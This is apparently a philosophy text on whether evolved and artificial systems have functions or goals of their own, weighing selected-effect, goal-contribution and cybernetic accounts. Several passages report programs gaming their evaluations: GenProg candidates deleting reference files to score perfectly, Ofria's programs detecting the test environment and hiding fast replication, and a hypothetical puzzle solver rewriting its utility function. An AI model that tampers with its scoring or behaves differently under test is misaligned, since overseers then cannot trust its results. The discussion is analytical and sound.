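The philosopher Justin Garson has extended the selected-effect account from things that reproduce to things that persist without reproducing. A developing brain forms more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than it will keep. Synapses between cells that tend to fire together survive, while many others disappear. On Garson's view, a surviving synapse can have a function even if it isn't a copy of an earlier one. Its function is whatever it did that led it to last when others did not. The same reasoning applies to behaviour that an animal learns by trial and error, since the animal repeats what brings a reward and drops what doesn't.

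The extension allows new functions to arise within a single lifetime. If a robot learned to find its charger, that behaviour could have a function even if none of the robot's ancestors had ever used a charger. Patterns that persist or disappear on a grid, as in the experiment Taylor proposed, could have functions without having offspring. A history is still necessary, however, so the first time a robot reaches its charger by chance, its movements do not yet have the function of getting it there.

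One worry is that persistence is too common to be enough for purpose. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson responds by requiring a population, a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Synapses compete with their neighbours, but a hard pebble's survival does not usually wear away a soft one. This condition excludes the pebbles and the leaking hose.

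Competition for space is common inside computers, though. A web browser keeps copies of pages in a limited store and, when the store is full, deletes those that nobody has requested lately. A page stays in the store because it has served requests, and it stays in place of other pages. If that is enough for a function, the page has the function of serving requests. Perhaps it does, but the only apparent purpose here is that of the engineers, who wanted the browser to be fast. Garson's extension does not by itself distinguish a system's own purpose from one its maker gave it.

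### Swampman and the first generation

If functions depend on history, two things can be physically identical and yet only one of them has functions. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp, destroyed him as he stood nearby, and by coincidence turned the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did. But it was not copied from earlier hearts, because nothing about them led to its being there, so on the selected-effect account pumping is not its function, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

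Most people find this hard to believe. Millikan had discussed a similar accidental double in 1984 and accepted the consequence. She regards her definition as a theory of what functions are, not a summary of how people use the word, and compares it to the definition of water as H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, whatever people called it. History also matters for some ordinary kinds of thing, such as banknotes, since even a perfect forgery is not a banknote.

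Swampman is hypothetical, but every run of artificial evolution begins with something like him. In a random starting population, about one vehicle in three has an L for food on the left. That L is there by chance, so it has no function, but if the computer copies the genome unchanged into the next generation, the copy's L does have one. The two vehicles drive identically, and swapping their files would change nothing in the simulation. The same is true of the self-copying programs that Knierim and colleagues found among random strings.

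The view that only the second vehicle's rule is for finding food must depend entirely on the rule's origin. Relying on origin is defensible when explaining why the population contains such rules, but much less convincing when deciding whether a particular vehicle is pursuing anything, because both vehicles would do exactly the same things to reach the food.

### New mutations and new gadgets

Milder versions of this problem arise in real organisms. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Dong and Piccinini, begins with a bacterium that gains the ability to digest a new sugar through a mutation. The trait helps the bacterium survive straight away, but on the selected-effect account it has no function until selection has acted. A newly invented gadget seems to pose the same problem. Dong and Piccinini prefer a goal-contribution account, on which a trait's functions are its regular contributions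 to an organism's goals of survival, development, reproduction and helping others.

Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, reply that most mutations modify something that already has a function. In the evolution of eyes, patches of cells first detected light, and a fold in such a patch then made it sensitive to direction. This sensitivity was at first a useful side effect of a patch whose function was to detect light, and it became a function once selection had favoured folded patches for it. If a mutation produced a wholly new ability from nothing, as in the *X-Men* comics, they think there would be nothing the new trait was supposed to do. Gadgets may need a separate theory, or they may get their functions from the designers and users who selected them.

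The evolution of EQU in Avida fits this reply well, since nearly all the instructions that produced it were already in place and many served simpler functions. On the selected-effect account, EQU itself was a lucky side effect in the first program that performed it, and became a function in that program's descendants. Dong and Piccinini could say that it already had a function in the first program, because it immediately increased that program's energy supply.

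Hundertmark and colleagues argued in a second reply, *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, that ignoring selection creates a problem for the goal-contribution account. If a pneumonia pandemic prevented most lungs from supplying oxygen, lungs would no longer make their regular contribution to survival. They would then seem to have lost their function, when we would want to say that they were malfunctioning. Dong and Piccinini (2024) answered in *Rethinking Functions* that a trait's function is what it does when it contributes to a goal. Even if few lungs contributed to survival during the pandemic, those that did would do so by supplying oxygen.

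They also proposed that a contribution is regular enough to count as a function if natural selection could act on it. This reverses the order of explanation, since an effect "can be selected for because it's a function". Their example is a bacterium that acquires an antibiotic-resistance gene from another bacterium. The gene protects the recipient immediately, although selection did not put it there. They concluded that both notions of function are useful, but that contribution to goals is the basic one.

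In the comments, Hundertmark pointed out that the definition included selection again, if only as a possibility. He also asked whether any trait of the relevant type actually had to perform the function. If none had to, a womb would have the function of releasing eggs, because a womb that released eggs would help an organism to reproduce. If at least one had to, the pandemic was still a problem. And a gene that moves between bacteria already has its own history of selection. The robots that Bredeche and Montanier simulated are a good parallel, because each received genomes from other robots, and those genomes had already spread through the population.

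Hundertmark and colleagues are right that a trait can be useful without being supposed to do what it does. But Dong and Piccinini are also right that the usefulness comes first, because selection would otherwise have nothing to favour. Dong and Piccinini's account has a serious limitation for evolved programs, however, because it derives the functions of an organism's parts from the organism's goals. Someone who doubts that the vehicle has any goals will also doubt that its rule contributes to them, unless the goals are those of the person using the vehicle.

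### Does the function explain the trait?

Defenders of the selected-effect account often claim, as a special advantage, that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. Christie and colleagues argue that this is true only in simple cases. Suppose striped zebras get fewer fly bites and the flies' preferences never change. Stripes then spread because they reduce bites, and reducing bites is also their function.

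Now suppose that the flies can evolve and tend to specialise on whichever pattern is most common. Stripes then reduce bites only while they are rare, and would attract flies if they became common. Stripes still have the function of reducing bites under the four conditions, but those conditions omit the main reason for the advantage, which was that stripes were rare.

Christie and colleagues' real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, which has an aggressive red-headed form and a more peaceful black-headed one. Red-headed birds win nesting holes from black-headed birds, but they lose time and energy fighting each other and raise their young less successfully as their numbers grow. About one bird in four has a red head. The aggression's function is to win nesting holes, but that does not explain why the proportion stays at a quarter instead of rising to 100 per cent. If black-headed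 birds had invaded an entirely red-headed population, the red-headed birds would have been the less fit form until their share fell to a quarter, and their aggression would then have no selected-effect function.

Changeable weather creates a similar problem. A plant might leave an average of 1 descendant in a good year and 0.5 in a drought, while a more cautious plant leaves 0.71 in either. The first plant has the higher average over the two years, 0.75 against 0.71. But growth multiplies from year to year, so after one good year and one drought the first plant has 0.5 descendants and the cautious plant has slightly more, about 0.504. Caution spreads because of its combined results in good years and droughts. Millikan's Normal conditions cover only the conditions in which a trait succeeded, so they leave out half of this explanation.

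These examples seriously weaken the claim that selected effects are uniquely able to explain traits. The finches' aggression may still be for something, and Christie and colleagues accept that a selected effect usually provides some relevant information about how a trait evolved. But they note that supporters of other theories of function can make this weaker claim too. What a heart does to keep an animal alive is also part of why the animal still has a heart.

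Among artificial systems, the selected-effect account explains traits best when the programmer has written a fixed score. If the computer tests each vehicle alone in the same world, "food left, turn left" has the same advantage whether one vehicle has it or all of them do. The account works less well for Bedau and Packard's bugs, which have no such score. They are closer to the finches, because they eat from the same lumps of food and a jump that helps one bug may stop helping once every bug makes it.

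### Functions as causes

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) object on more basic grounds in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. They describe natural selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others. Organisms, not selection, pump blood, find food and produce offspring, and selection presupposes this work. The two therefore argue that defining a function by the outcome of selection puts the effect in the place of the cause.

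They also see a vicious regress. If a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, and what those did counts as functional only because of still earlier hearts, it seems that no heart could have been the source of the function. The objection fails in this form, because the four conditions require that ancestral hearts pumped blood and that this helped their owners, but not that pumping was already a function. The first heart could have pumped by chance, just as the first vehicle could have had its L by chance.

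Some of their other criticisms apply only to loose versions of the account. Animals inherit both the redness of heart muscle and its ability to pump, but condition 3 gives a function only to the feature that made a difference to reproduction. They also ask how William Harvey could have discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. A defender can answer that Harvey discovered what hearts do for the body without knowing the history that makes this their function, much as people could identify water before they knew any chemistry.

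The point about work is harder to dismiss. García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose to identify functions by the work an organism is doing at each moment to maintain or reproduce itself, against the constant tendency of its parts to break down. A mammal's metabolism, for instance, has the function of keeping it warm because it replaces the heat escaping from the body's surface. This requires no history, so Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat. (It is close to the organizational account, on which a part's function is its contribution to maintaining a system that in turn maintains that part.)

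In nature, as García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe it, organisms do the work of reproducing and the environment only filters them. Genetic algorithms reverse these roles. In the vehicle example, the computer draws the parents, copies their genomes and runs the next generation, while the vehicle contributes only its score. The vehicle doesn't keep itself going either, since the computer runs good and bad vehicles for the same length of time. Its rule therefore has no function on García-Valdecasas and Deacon's account, though it has one on the selected-effect account. The filter isn't passive either, because a programmer told the computer to count food. If the programmer had told it to subtract food from the score, the same procedure would have spread a rule for turning away from food.

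## If a programmer sets the fitness function, whose goal is it?

One could argue that the vehicles have no goal of their own, since changing one sign in the score can turn food-seeking vehicles into food-avoiding ones. On this view, the programmer wanted something to find food, and the vehicles are a means to that end, as a dishwasher is a means to clean plates.

Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, turns this thought into an argument. Artificial life is the field that builds and simulates lifelike systems, and some of its researchers hope to learn about the autonomy of organisms by building autonomous artefacts. An engineer may call a robot autonomous simply because it works without human intervention. Popa is interested in a more demanding sense, in which a system acts to achieve goals in its environment or even sets its own. The field tends to assume that organisms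 and artefacts differ only in degree here. Popa argues against that assumption:

1. If the difference is only one of degree, similar types of explanation should be available for the behaviour of both.
2. Evolutionary history explains the functions of organisms' traits and behaviours. It cannot do this for artificial life, which has no evolutionary history.
3. Therefore the difference is not only one of degree.

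Popa thinks a research agenda takes the place of the history that artificial systems lack. A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient because its ancestors survived by doing so, but to explain what an artificial creature does, we eventually have to mention what somebody wanted it for. She allows that such a system may set lesser goals along the way, but she holds that its ultimate goals are the experimenter's and that its autonomy works as an extension of human agency.

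Popa relies on the selected-effect account because it keeps purposes and explains them naturally. She considers Cummins's analysis as an alternative, but on that analysis the question of whose goal a part serves would hardly come up.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than the claim that the goals belong to researchers. An artificial system could differ in kind from an organism and still have goals that are its own or nobody's. The argument depends mostly on its second premise.

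### Do evolved programs lack an evolutionary history?

Taken literally, the premise is false for the vehicles, because their ancestors varied and those that found more food left more copies on average.

Popa anticipates this objection. She says a programmer could write a criterion that keeps some virtual entities and discards others, but the whole procedure would be part of the programmer's design. The survivors would be there because they matched the criterion, not because they belonged to a type that had persisted through some effect of a trait. At most, the program would simulate an environment in which the trait mattered, and the survivors would mimic a behaviour rather than behave autonomously. Her example of the programmer's role is Sims's image program, in which a person picked the pictures they liked.

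With a written score, however, matching the criterion and having a useful effect are compatible explanations. The best of the starting vehicles matched the criterion by finding 8 units of food, partly because it turned left when food was on its left. The criterion explains why food mattered, and the turn helps explain why this vehicle found so much of it. Similarly, a cold climate explains why warmth matters to an animal, and thick fur helps explain how the animal stays warm. Somebody chose the vehicle's criterion with an end in view, whereas nobody chose the climate. But this difference concerns who was behind the vehicle's history of selection, so it presupposes that the vehicle has such a history.

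The charge of mere simulation is also only partly right. The computer does copy genomes, and some of them do become more common in its memory. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) say in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that digital populations can be seen as real instances of evolution. But the food is no more real than the rain in a simulated storm, since a vehicle that "eats" only raises a number.

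Popa's reply is much weaker for implicit selection, where there is no criterion to match. In Bredeche and Montanier's simulation, some of the genomes that spread led their robots to move towards food, which kept the robots moving and in contact with others. Those genomes persisted because of an effect they had, which is how Popa herself describes selection in organisms.

She could still point out that Bredeche and Montanier built the robots' world for their own reasons. But those reasons explain why the experiment took place, not why one genome spread and another vanished, and the researchers would have learned something whichever genome spread. A microbiologist who keeps bacteria short of sugar also has research aims, and hardly anyone would conclude that the bacteria seek sugar on her behalf.

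So the second premise fails for implicit selection. For explicit selection, it needs rewording: evolved programs have a history, but a human intention shaped it.

### Xenobots

Popa's main example is the xenobot, a small construct of living frog cells that Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2020. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design xenobots on a computer for tasks such as moving, pushing or carrying objects, and acting as a group. They then took cells from early embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and shaped them by hand to match the designs.

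Popa argues that xenobots pursue human goals, based on how the scientists described their work. They started from a "desired behavior" and hoped that others would use the method to build living machines that deliver drugs inside the body or help clean up the environment. The xenobots' autonomy therefore amounts to performing their tasks without help. Popa also draws on a commentary by Philip Ball, who asked whether something that cannot reproduce counts as an organism. She points out that the engineers gave the cells different roles from the ones they had evolved to perform.

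Popa says that the behaviour of xenobots has no evolutionary history, but this seems only half right. The designs have an evolutionary history, because the algorithm kept those that did better at the task, and so do the cells, which descend from a long line of frogs. But no single history joins the two, since no earlier construct of frog cells moved in this way and left offspring because of it. Xenobots therefore support Popa's argument well, but they are a poor model for evolved programs, whose ancestors did the same things in the same medium.

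Popa thinks artificial life forms might still teach us something about biological autonomy if they could develop traits and behaviours outside the constraints of the research programme. The ability to reproduce would not be enough by itself, because the result might be equivalent to selective breeding.

### The dairy cow

Selective breeding does not obviously count against a trait having a function. In *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, Kingma argues that human selection is natural selection. She considers a hypothetical organism that engineers assemble from scratch, without any living parent. She argues that it has both a history of selection and biological functions, although, like Swampman, it seems to lack the first and therefore the second.

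Kingma first considers who does the selecting. She argues that attracting human help is now a biological function of the Holstein dairy cow's milk. Holsteins give far more milk than a calf could drink, and a vet once told her that the breed was on the brink of physiological collapse. But their milk has won them human protection and help with reproduction, which has made them extraordinarily successful at outcompeting other cows. Flowers likewise spend energy on nectar, which attracts bees, and aphids produce a sweet discharge that feeds the ants that protect them. Nobody says that nectar has a function only for the bees, so Kingma rejects the view that the extra milk has a function only for farmers and that, biologically, the cow should produce just enough for her calf. In her view, anyone who objects that humans are a special case has put humans outside nature. One could equally describe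 cows as domesticating humans, by favouring adults who can digest milk.

Kingma's other step is to argue that a trait can pass to the next generation even when the organisms that have it don't breed. Seedless watermelons cannot reproduce, so growers make them by crossing two seeded parental lines, and they make more because people enjoyed the last ones. The trait therefore reaches the next generation partly through the growers' knowledge. Soldier ants also leave no offspring, but successful ones help their queen produce more soldiers, and no one denies that soldier ants' traits have functions. If this counts as reproduction, so does rebuilding a cell from the instructions in a scientific paper. The trial and error behind those instructions is the cell's history of selection.

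This would also strengthen the case for the vehicles. If a scientific paper can transmit a trait, a computer file surely can too, so it no longer matters much that the vehicles don't copy their own genomes. Even the xenobots might qualify, since their design passed from a computer to the people who built them.

But Kingma's conclusion is about organisms, and she leaves open whether other artefacts have biological functions. One option she mentions is to reserve the word "biological" for the functions of living things, while treating all selected functions as basically alike. Another is to regard guns and cars as people's equivalent of birds' nests, with functions that belong to the extended human organism. On the second option, an evolved program would have a biological function, but as part of the programmer's equipment, which is close to Popa's view.

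Popa accepts that bred animals have biological functions, but she denies that the functions breeders favour are the traits' proper functions, meaning the ones their own natural history gave them. Breeders modify or co-opt traits that natural selection has already shaped. Milk, for example, was for feeding calves long before anyone kept cows. She also denies that the explanation works equally well from the cow's side, since explaining the Holstein's yield requires mentioning what people intended, but nobody explains human tolerance of milk by what cows intended. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related doubt in a 2008 interview quoted by HuffPost. He called Darwin's use of breeding as a model for natural selection questionable, because nature has no designer.

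Popa is right about the asymmetry. But a farmer who has never heard of breeding might still take the best care of whichever cow gives the most milk. Her calves are then more likely to survive, so if yield is heritable it will rise over the generations, just as it would under a planned breeding programme. It would be odd if the function of the milk depended on whether the farmer meant this to happen. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is whatever it did that led to more copies of it, and the farmer's intention is at most one cause of the copying. Popa adds a condition to this account by requiring that no intention be involved.

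She may still be right to add it when the question is whose goal it is. Kingma also discusses the OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse designed to develop cancer. Researchers keep breeding these mice because they get tumours, so on Kingma's account the tumours contribute to the strain's reproductive success. That may well be their function, but it is hard to believe that getting cancer is a goal of the mouse. It seems, then, that a trait can have a function without serving any goal of the animal.

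The cow also has many traits that did not come from breeding by farmers. Without human selection, she would still have a heart for pumping blood and a mouth for eating grass, whereas a vehicle without its fitness function would have no history of selection.

### Persistence and the imposed task

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) places artificial evolution between two clearer cases, which differ in the source of the utility function, the measure that an intelligent system acts to increase. A chess program gets its utility function from its maker. An organism's is implicit and is the persistence of its species rather than of the individual, since types that copy themselves successfully continue and the rest die out. The paper is about machines far more intelligent than people, but the distinction applies to simple ones too.

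Menezes calls programs produced by artificial evolution a "less clear situation". One can say that their ultimate goal is persistence, as it is for organisms. But people have designed the programs' environment so that the programs persist by solving an external problem.

The difference matters most if a system can change its own utility function. Menezes imagines a program that solves a sliding puzzle, in which eight numbered blocks have to be put in order on a three-by-three grid. If $S$ is the arrangement of the blocks and $n$ is the number of moves so far, the utility is

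$u(S) = \begin{cases} 100 - n & \text{if } S \text{ is in order} \\ -n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

In his example, the shortest solution takes two moves and scores 98. If the program could also replace the scoring formula with one that always gives infinity, no arrangement of blocks could score higher, so it would make that change and leave the puzzle alone. An animal that did the equivalent and always felt well fed would starve, and its kind would disappear.

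An evolved program can score well by tampering with how it is scored, as in a case reported by Lehman and colleagues. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidates in one experiment by comparing their output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, so the scoring routine had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

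This supports the idea that persistence comes first and the task is only a means to it. The candidates had stopped doing the task but were still copied because they had perfect scores. However, they had done nothing to keep themselves going. The computer copied them, and the researchers could stop this by fixing the scoring routine. As Menezes observes, evolved programs have never escaped the constraints of the environments in which they evolved.

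Persistence may not be a goal at all. Menezes admits that it is almost a tautology, because the types still around are the ones that persisted, and the same is true of the pebbles on a beach.

### Creatures that fall over

Researchers often get something they did not want from artificial evolution, which is awkward for the view that the goals of evolved systems belong to the researchers. In 1994 Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network to control the joints. He hoped they would walk or slither, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Instead they evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

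Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he bred creatures to jump. At first he scored the highest point reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and some of the winners were tall towers that did not move. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures that scored almost ten times better but still didn't jump. They had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

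These cases show that an evolved behaviour can have an end that the programmer did not have in mind. Sims did not want his creatures to fall over, so falling was not his goal. On the selected-effect account, the function of falling was to produce a high average speed over ten seconds. His formula measured exactly that, so the creatures were not pursuing an end of their own in defiance of his score. The mismatch was between what Sims wanted and what his formula measured. The falling depended on the score, so to get rid of it he gave the creatures time to settle before he began to reward movement.

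An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria is a harder case for Popa. Ofria was studying how self-copying programs adapt to high mutation rates, and he needed to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

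Copying rates held steady at first, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, and they copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He then varied the inputs as in the normal environment, but the rates continued to rise. Programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could benefit from them afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, while the system ran, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

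Explicit and implicit selection worked against each other here. Ofria's test represented the research agenda, and faster copying spread in spite of it, so any goal the faster copying served was not Ofria's. This seems very close to the possibility Popa left open, that traits could develop outside the constraints of the research programme.

If evolved programs do something their programmer didn't want, that doesn't show that the goal was their own. Rust spreads over a car against the owner's wishes, and nobody thinks rust has goals. But even when a result is exactly what the maker intended, the goal may not be the maker's alone. A sheepdog does what its breeders wanted, and it seems to want to do it too.

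Lenski and colleagues rewarded EQU, and programs evolved that performed it. If they had meant to reward something else but typed in EQU by mistake, exactly the same programs could have evolved. If those programs had a goal of their own in one case, they had it in the other, because the two cases would differ only in what the researchers intended.

### Are human purposes borrowed too?

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a thought experiment to argue that it is not unusual for purposes to come from elsewhere. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't count on your distant descendants to look after it. You could build it into a fixed installation with a good energy supply, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So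 you place it inside a giant robot.

The robot has to find energy and keep out of danger. You will be asleep, so it must also make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have the same idea, it may need to compete or ally with their robots. It might start projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to do something that defeats your purpose.

Many philosophers would say that such a robot has only the purposes its owner gave it. Dennett replied that human purposes would then be derived too. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes, and on this picture a body protects its genes much as the robot protects the sleeper. Dennett held that human purposes are real, but that they derive from natural selection just as a robot's derive from its engineers. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise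 at how readily philosophers dismissed this suggestion, given that the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

Dennett's topic was intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought or a map is. But he believed that what an internal state is about depends on what it is for, so his argument also applies to purposes. If he is right, a purpose can be genuine even if it has an outside source, so the vehicle's purpose could be genuine even though someone wrote its fitness function.

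Dennett acknowledged that engineers have foresight and natural selection has none. Fodor thought this difference was decisive. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996), he argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything in Dennett's evolutionary story. In a passage quoted on the blog Unspeak, he points out that there is no Mother Nature, so she cannot have had any traits in mind when selecting them. He welcomes metaphors in science but says it should be possible to replace them with something literal. This suggests replying to Dennett that a robot can get a purpose from the sleeper, but people cannot get theirs from natural selection, because it has none.

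In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett replied that Fodor had missed the chief beauty of Darwin's theory, which is that meaning can come gradually from what has no meaning, just as living things came from non-living ones. This is a good answer to the claim that purposes need a purposeful source. But it also makes "derived" an odd word for our purposes, since they would be the first real ones in the series.

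Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises a different difficulty. For a purpose to be derived, something outside the system must at least partly explain it. A programmer's design explains what a program does, but philosophers disagree about whether selection explains why an individual has its traits. Suppose an animal has two offspring, only one of which has a useful new trait. The other dies young, and the survivor passes the trait to a daughter. Elliott Sober would say that the daughter has the trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and that her uncle's death made no difference to her. Neander replies that selection helps to explain such traits when changes build up over many generations. Dennett could also claim only that selection explains why a trait is present in the population, which Nanay agrees would be enough for this part of the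 argument.

A fitness function determines which vehicles are removed and which are copied, but it does not specify their rules. If Sober is right that selection does not explain why an individual has its traits, then the fitness function does not explain why a particular vehicle turns left, and the programmer contributes less to its behaviour than to that of a vehicle with hand-written rules. Those who side with Neander will say that the fitness function explains more than this, at least after many generations.

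On Fodor's view, a programmer who writes a score has a purpose that the vehicle could borrow, whereas robots that evolve without a score have nobody from whom to borrow the purpose of finding food. But this does not show that the robots have a purpose of their own, because a river has nobody to borrow from either, and it has no purpose. Dennett's robot may seem to have its own purposes because it can plan, learn from its mistakes and get out of the way of a motorway that its owner never foresaw. The vehicle has one fixed response to each of four sensor states, and would do none of these things even if nobody had written its score.

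## Do flexible behaviour and a self-model make the goal the system's own?

Dennett's robot is far more flexible than the vehicle, and several philosophers and scientists have held that such differences decide whether a system has a goal. On their view, having a goal depends on what the system does or what happens inside it, not on who built it or why.

### Purpose as feedback

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defended a purely behavioural version of this idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. As Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents*, they proposed to ignore a system's internal structure and study only how its outputs relate to its inputs. They called behaviour purposeful if it is directed at a final condition in which the system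 has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with negative feedback, in which any departure from the goal leads to a change that reduces the departure. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for the snake to correct it.

Torpedoes and thermostats can behave teleologically by this definition, and so can an evolved vehicle. Suppose its genome makes it turn towards food when it senses food on one side and drive straight when it senses food on both. Each turn changes what the sensors register, and the new reading determines the next turn. If someone nudges the vehicle off course, it will turn back towards the food.

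But a person hidden inside a full-sized version could read the same sensors and work the motors by the same rules. It would look the same from the outside, even though the goal would be the person's. A definition that ignores what is inside a system therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

Rosenblueth and Wiener nevertheless regarded the purposes of such machines as intrinsic. Tugby recounts their 1950 argument that a machine may be directed at something its designer never intended, as when a weapon persistently pursues the wrong target. But, as with Ofria's self-copying programs, departing from the designer's wishes does not make the goal the machine's own.

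Nahas, drawing on mid-twentieth-century critics such as Hans Jonas and Georges Canguilhem, objects that cybernetics leaves out the agent, the one who has the goal and benefits if it is achieved. An artefact has a purpose because some agent makes or uses it, so comparing organisms with artefacts cannot explain why organisms have purposes. This is a good reason not to model the bacterium on the torpedo. The objection does not settle whether an artificial system could itself be an agent, or what it would need to become one.

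### Marbles, missiles and steam engines

The philosopher Ernest Nagel made the behavioural idea more exact. His two marks of goal-directedness were plasticity (reaching the goal by different routes or from different starting points) and persistence (making up for disturbances on the way). To test for persistence, Nagel considered a change in one part of a system that would, by itself, take the system out of its goal state. If the other parts then change so that the system stays in that state or returns to it, the system is "directively organized", as a thermostat is.

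A marble in a bowl also seems to pass this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone flicks it. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the states of a system's parts be independent of one another. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the steam supply to an engine. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms. Nobody can disconnect the marble's position from the force that pulls it back, because the laws of motion fix both.

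The vehicle passes this stricter test. If someone cuts the wires between its controller and its motors, food on the left no longer constrains how the wheels move. But the thermostat also passes, so the requirement excludes only the marble.

Another response is to count the marble as goal-directed, but only to a very low degree. Nagel accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and the biologist Daniel McShea has developed this idea. The marble compensates for a few disturbances inside the bowl and none outside it, while a homing missile compensates for almost anything its target does and so is highly goal-directed. Tugby is sympathetic to this liberal view, which deals well with borderline cases. But a high degree of goal-directedness does not make a goal the system's own. Most people would still say that the aim of destroying the target belongs to whoever launched the missile.

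McShea has also argued that a goal-directed system gets its direction from a larger structure around it, such as the chemical gradient around a bacterium. If he is right, flexible behaviour is evidence about a system's surroundings as much as about the system itself.

### Goals that a system never reaches

Behavioural accounts also have trouble with failure. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog seems to be trying to get out, but if nobody ever opens the door, it never reaches the goal by any route.

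A dog's goal of leaving can't be defined by saying that it would leave if the door opened, because it might feel the bitter cold outside and decide to stay, even though it had been trying to leave until then. Adding "provided that its goal has not changed" would define goals in terms of goals. Frederick Adams proposed instead that an internal representation fixes the goal, as the position of the dial might in a thermostat. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, and suspects that saying it does is only a metaphor borrowed from minds.

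Tugby's own solution relies on powers, which are real properties directed by their nature at certain outcomes. Salt has the power to dissolve in water even if it stays dry forever. This power is directed at dissolving as a type of event, which Tugby thinks exists whether or not any piece of salt ever dissolves. He holds that all powers, including an electron's charge, are directed at ends, but that only complex systems with plastic and persistent powers have goals. He derives functions from goals, so functions ultimately depend on powers too.

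On this view, a machine's goals depend on its present powers, not on its designer's intentions or its history. A vehicle that turns towards food has the same goal whether its rules arose at random in the first generation or were inherited over a hundred generations. This avoids the odd result that a copy has a purpose when the identical original had none. But it also means that a thermostat nobody ever switches on has a goal of its own.

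It is also unclear which end a power is directed at. If the programmer scatters decoys that trigger the food sensors but add nothing to the score, the vehicle will drive to those as well. Its behaviour fits both a power directed at food and a power directed at anything that triggers its sensors. *E. coli* raises the same problem, because it also swims towards attractants it cannot metabolize. Tugby says that the goal is whatever the system's characteristic powers are directed at, which leaves both possibilities open. On the selected-effect account, the goal is food, because reaching food led to more copies of the rule and reaching decoys did not. The powers view may therefore need to be supplemented with the system's history, or with facts about what the system needs.

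### Learning what an action leads to

The philosopher Fred Dretske set a higher bar, which excludes thermostats. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions for a piece of behaviour to be an action:

1. Internal states of a certain type correlate with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in one of those states.
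3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

A bird that finds red pellets tasty may learn to peck at them selectively. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation the state comes to cause pecking. Dretske would say that a thought about pellets governs the bird's pecking.

Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin answers that if evolution or design were enough, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He also suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original form. He acknowledges that the learning requirement needs more defence than this, but grants it to Dretske. Bedau and Packard, by contrast, counted the jumps of their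 hardwired bugs as purposive.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It assigned each category a probability for each picture, and the training procedure adjusted the network's weights by comparing these probabilities with the correct label. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to pursue anything, since its answer has no effect on which picture it gets next.

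In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each action, and its actions affect the situations it meets later. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimated a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the total reward it could expect from then on. After each action it corrected the estimate in the direction of the error

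$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action available there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

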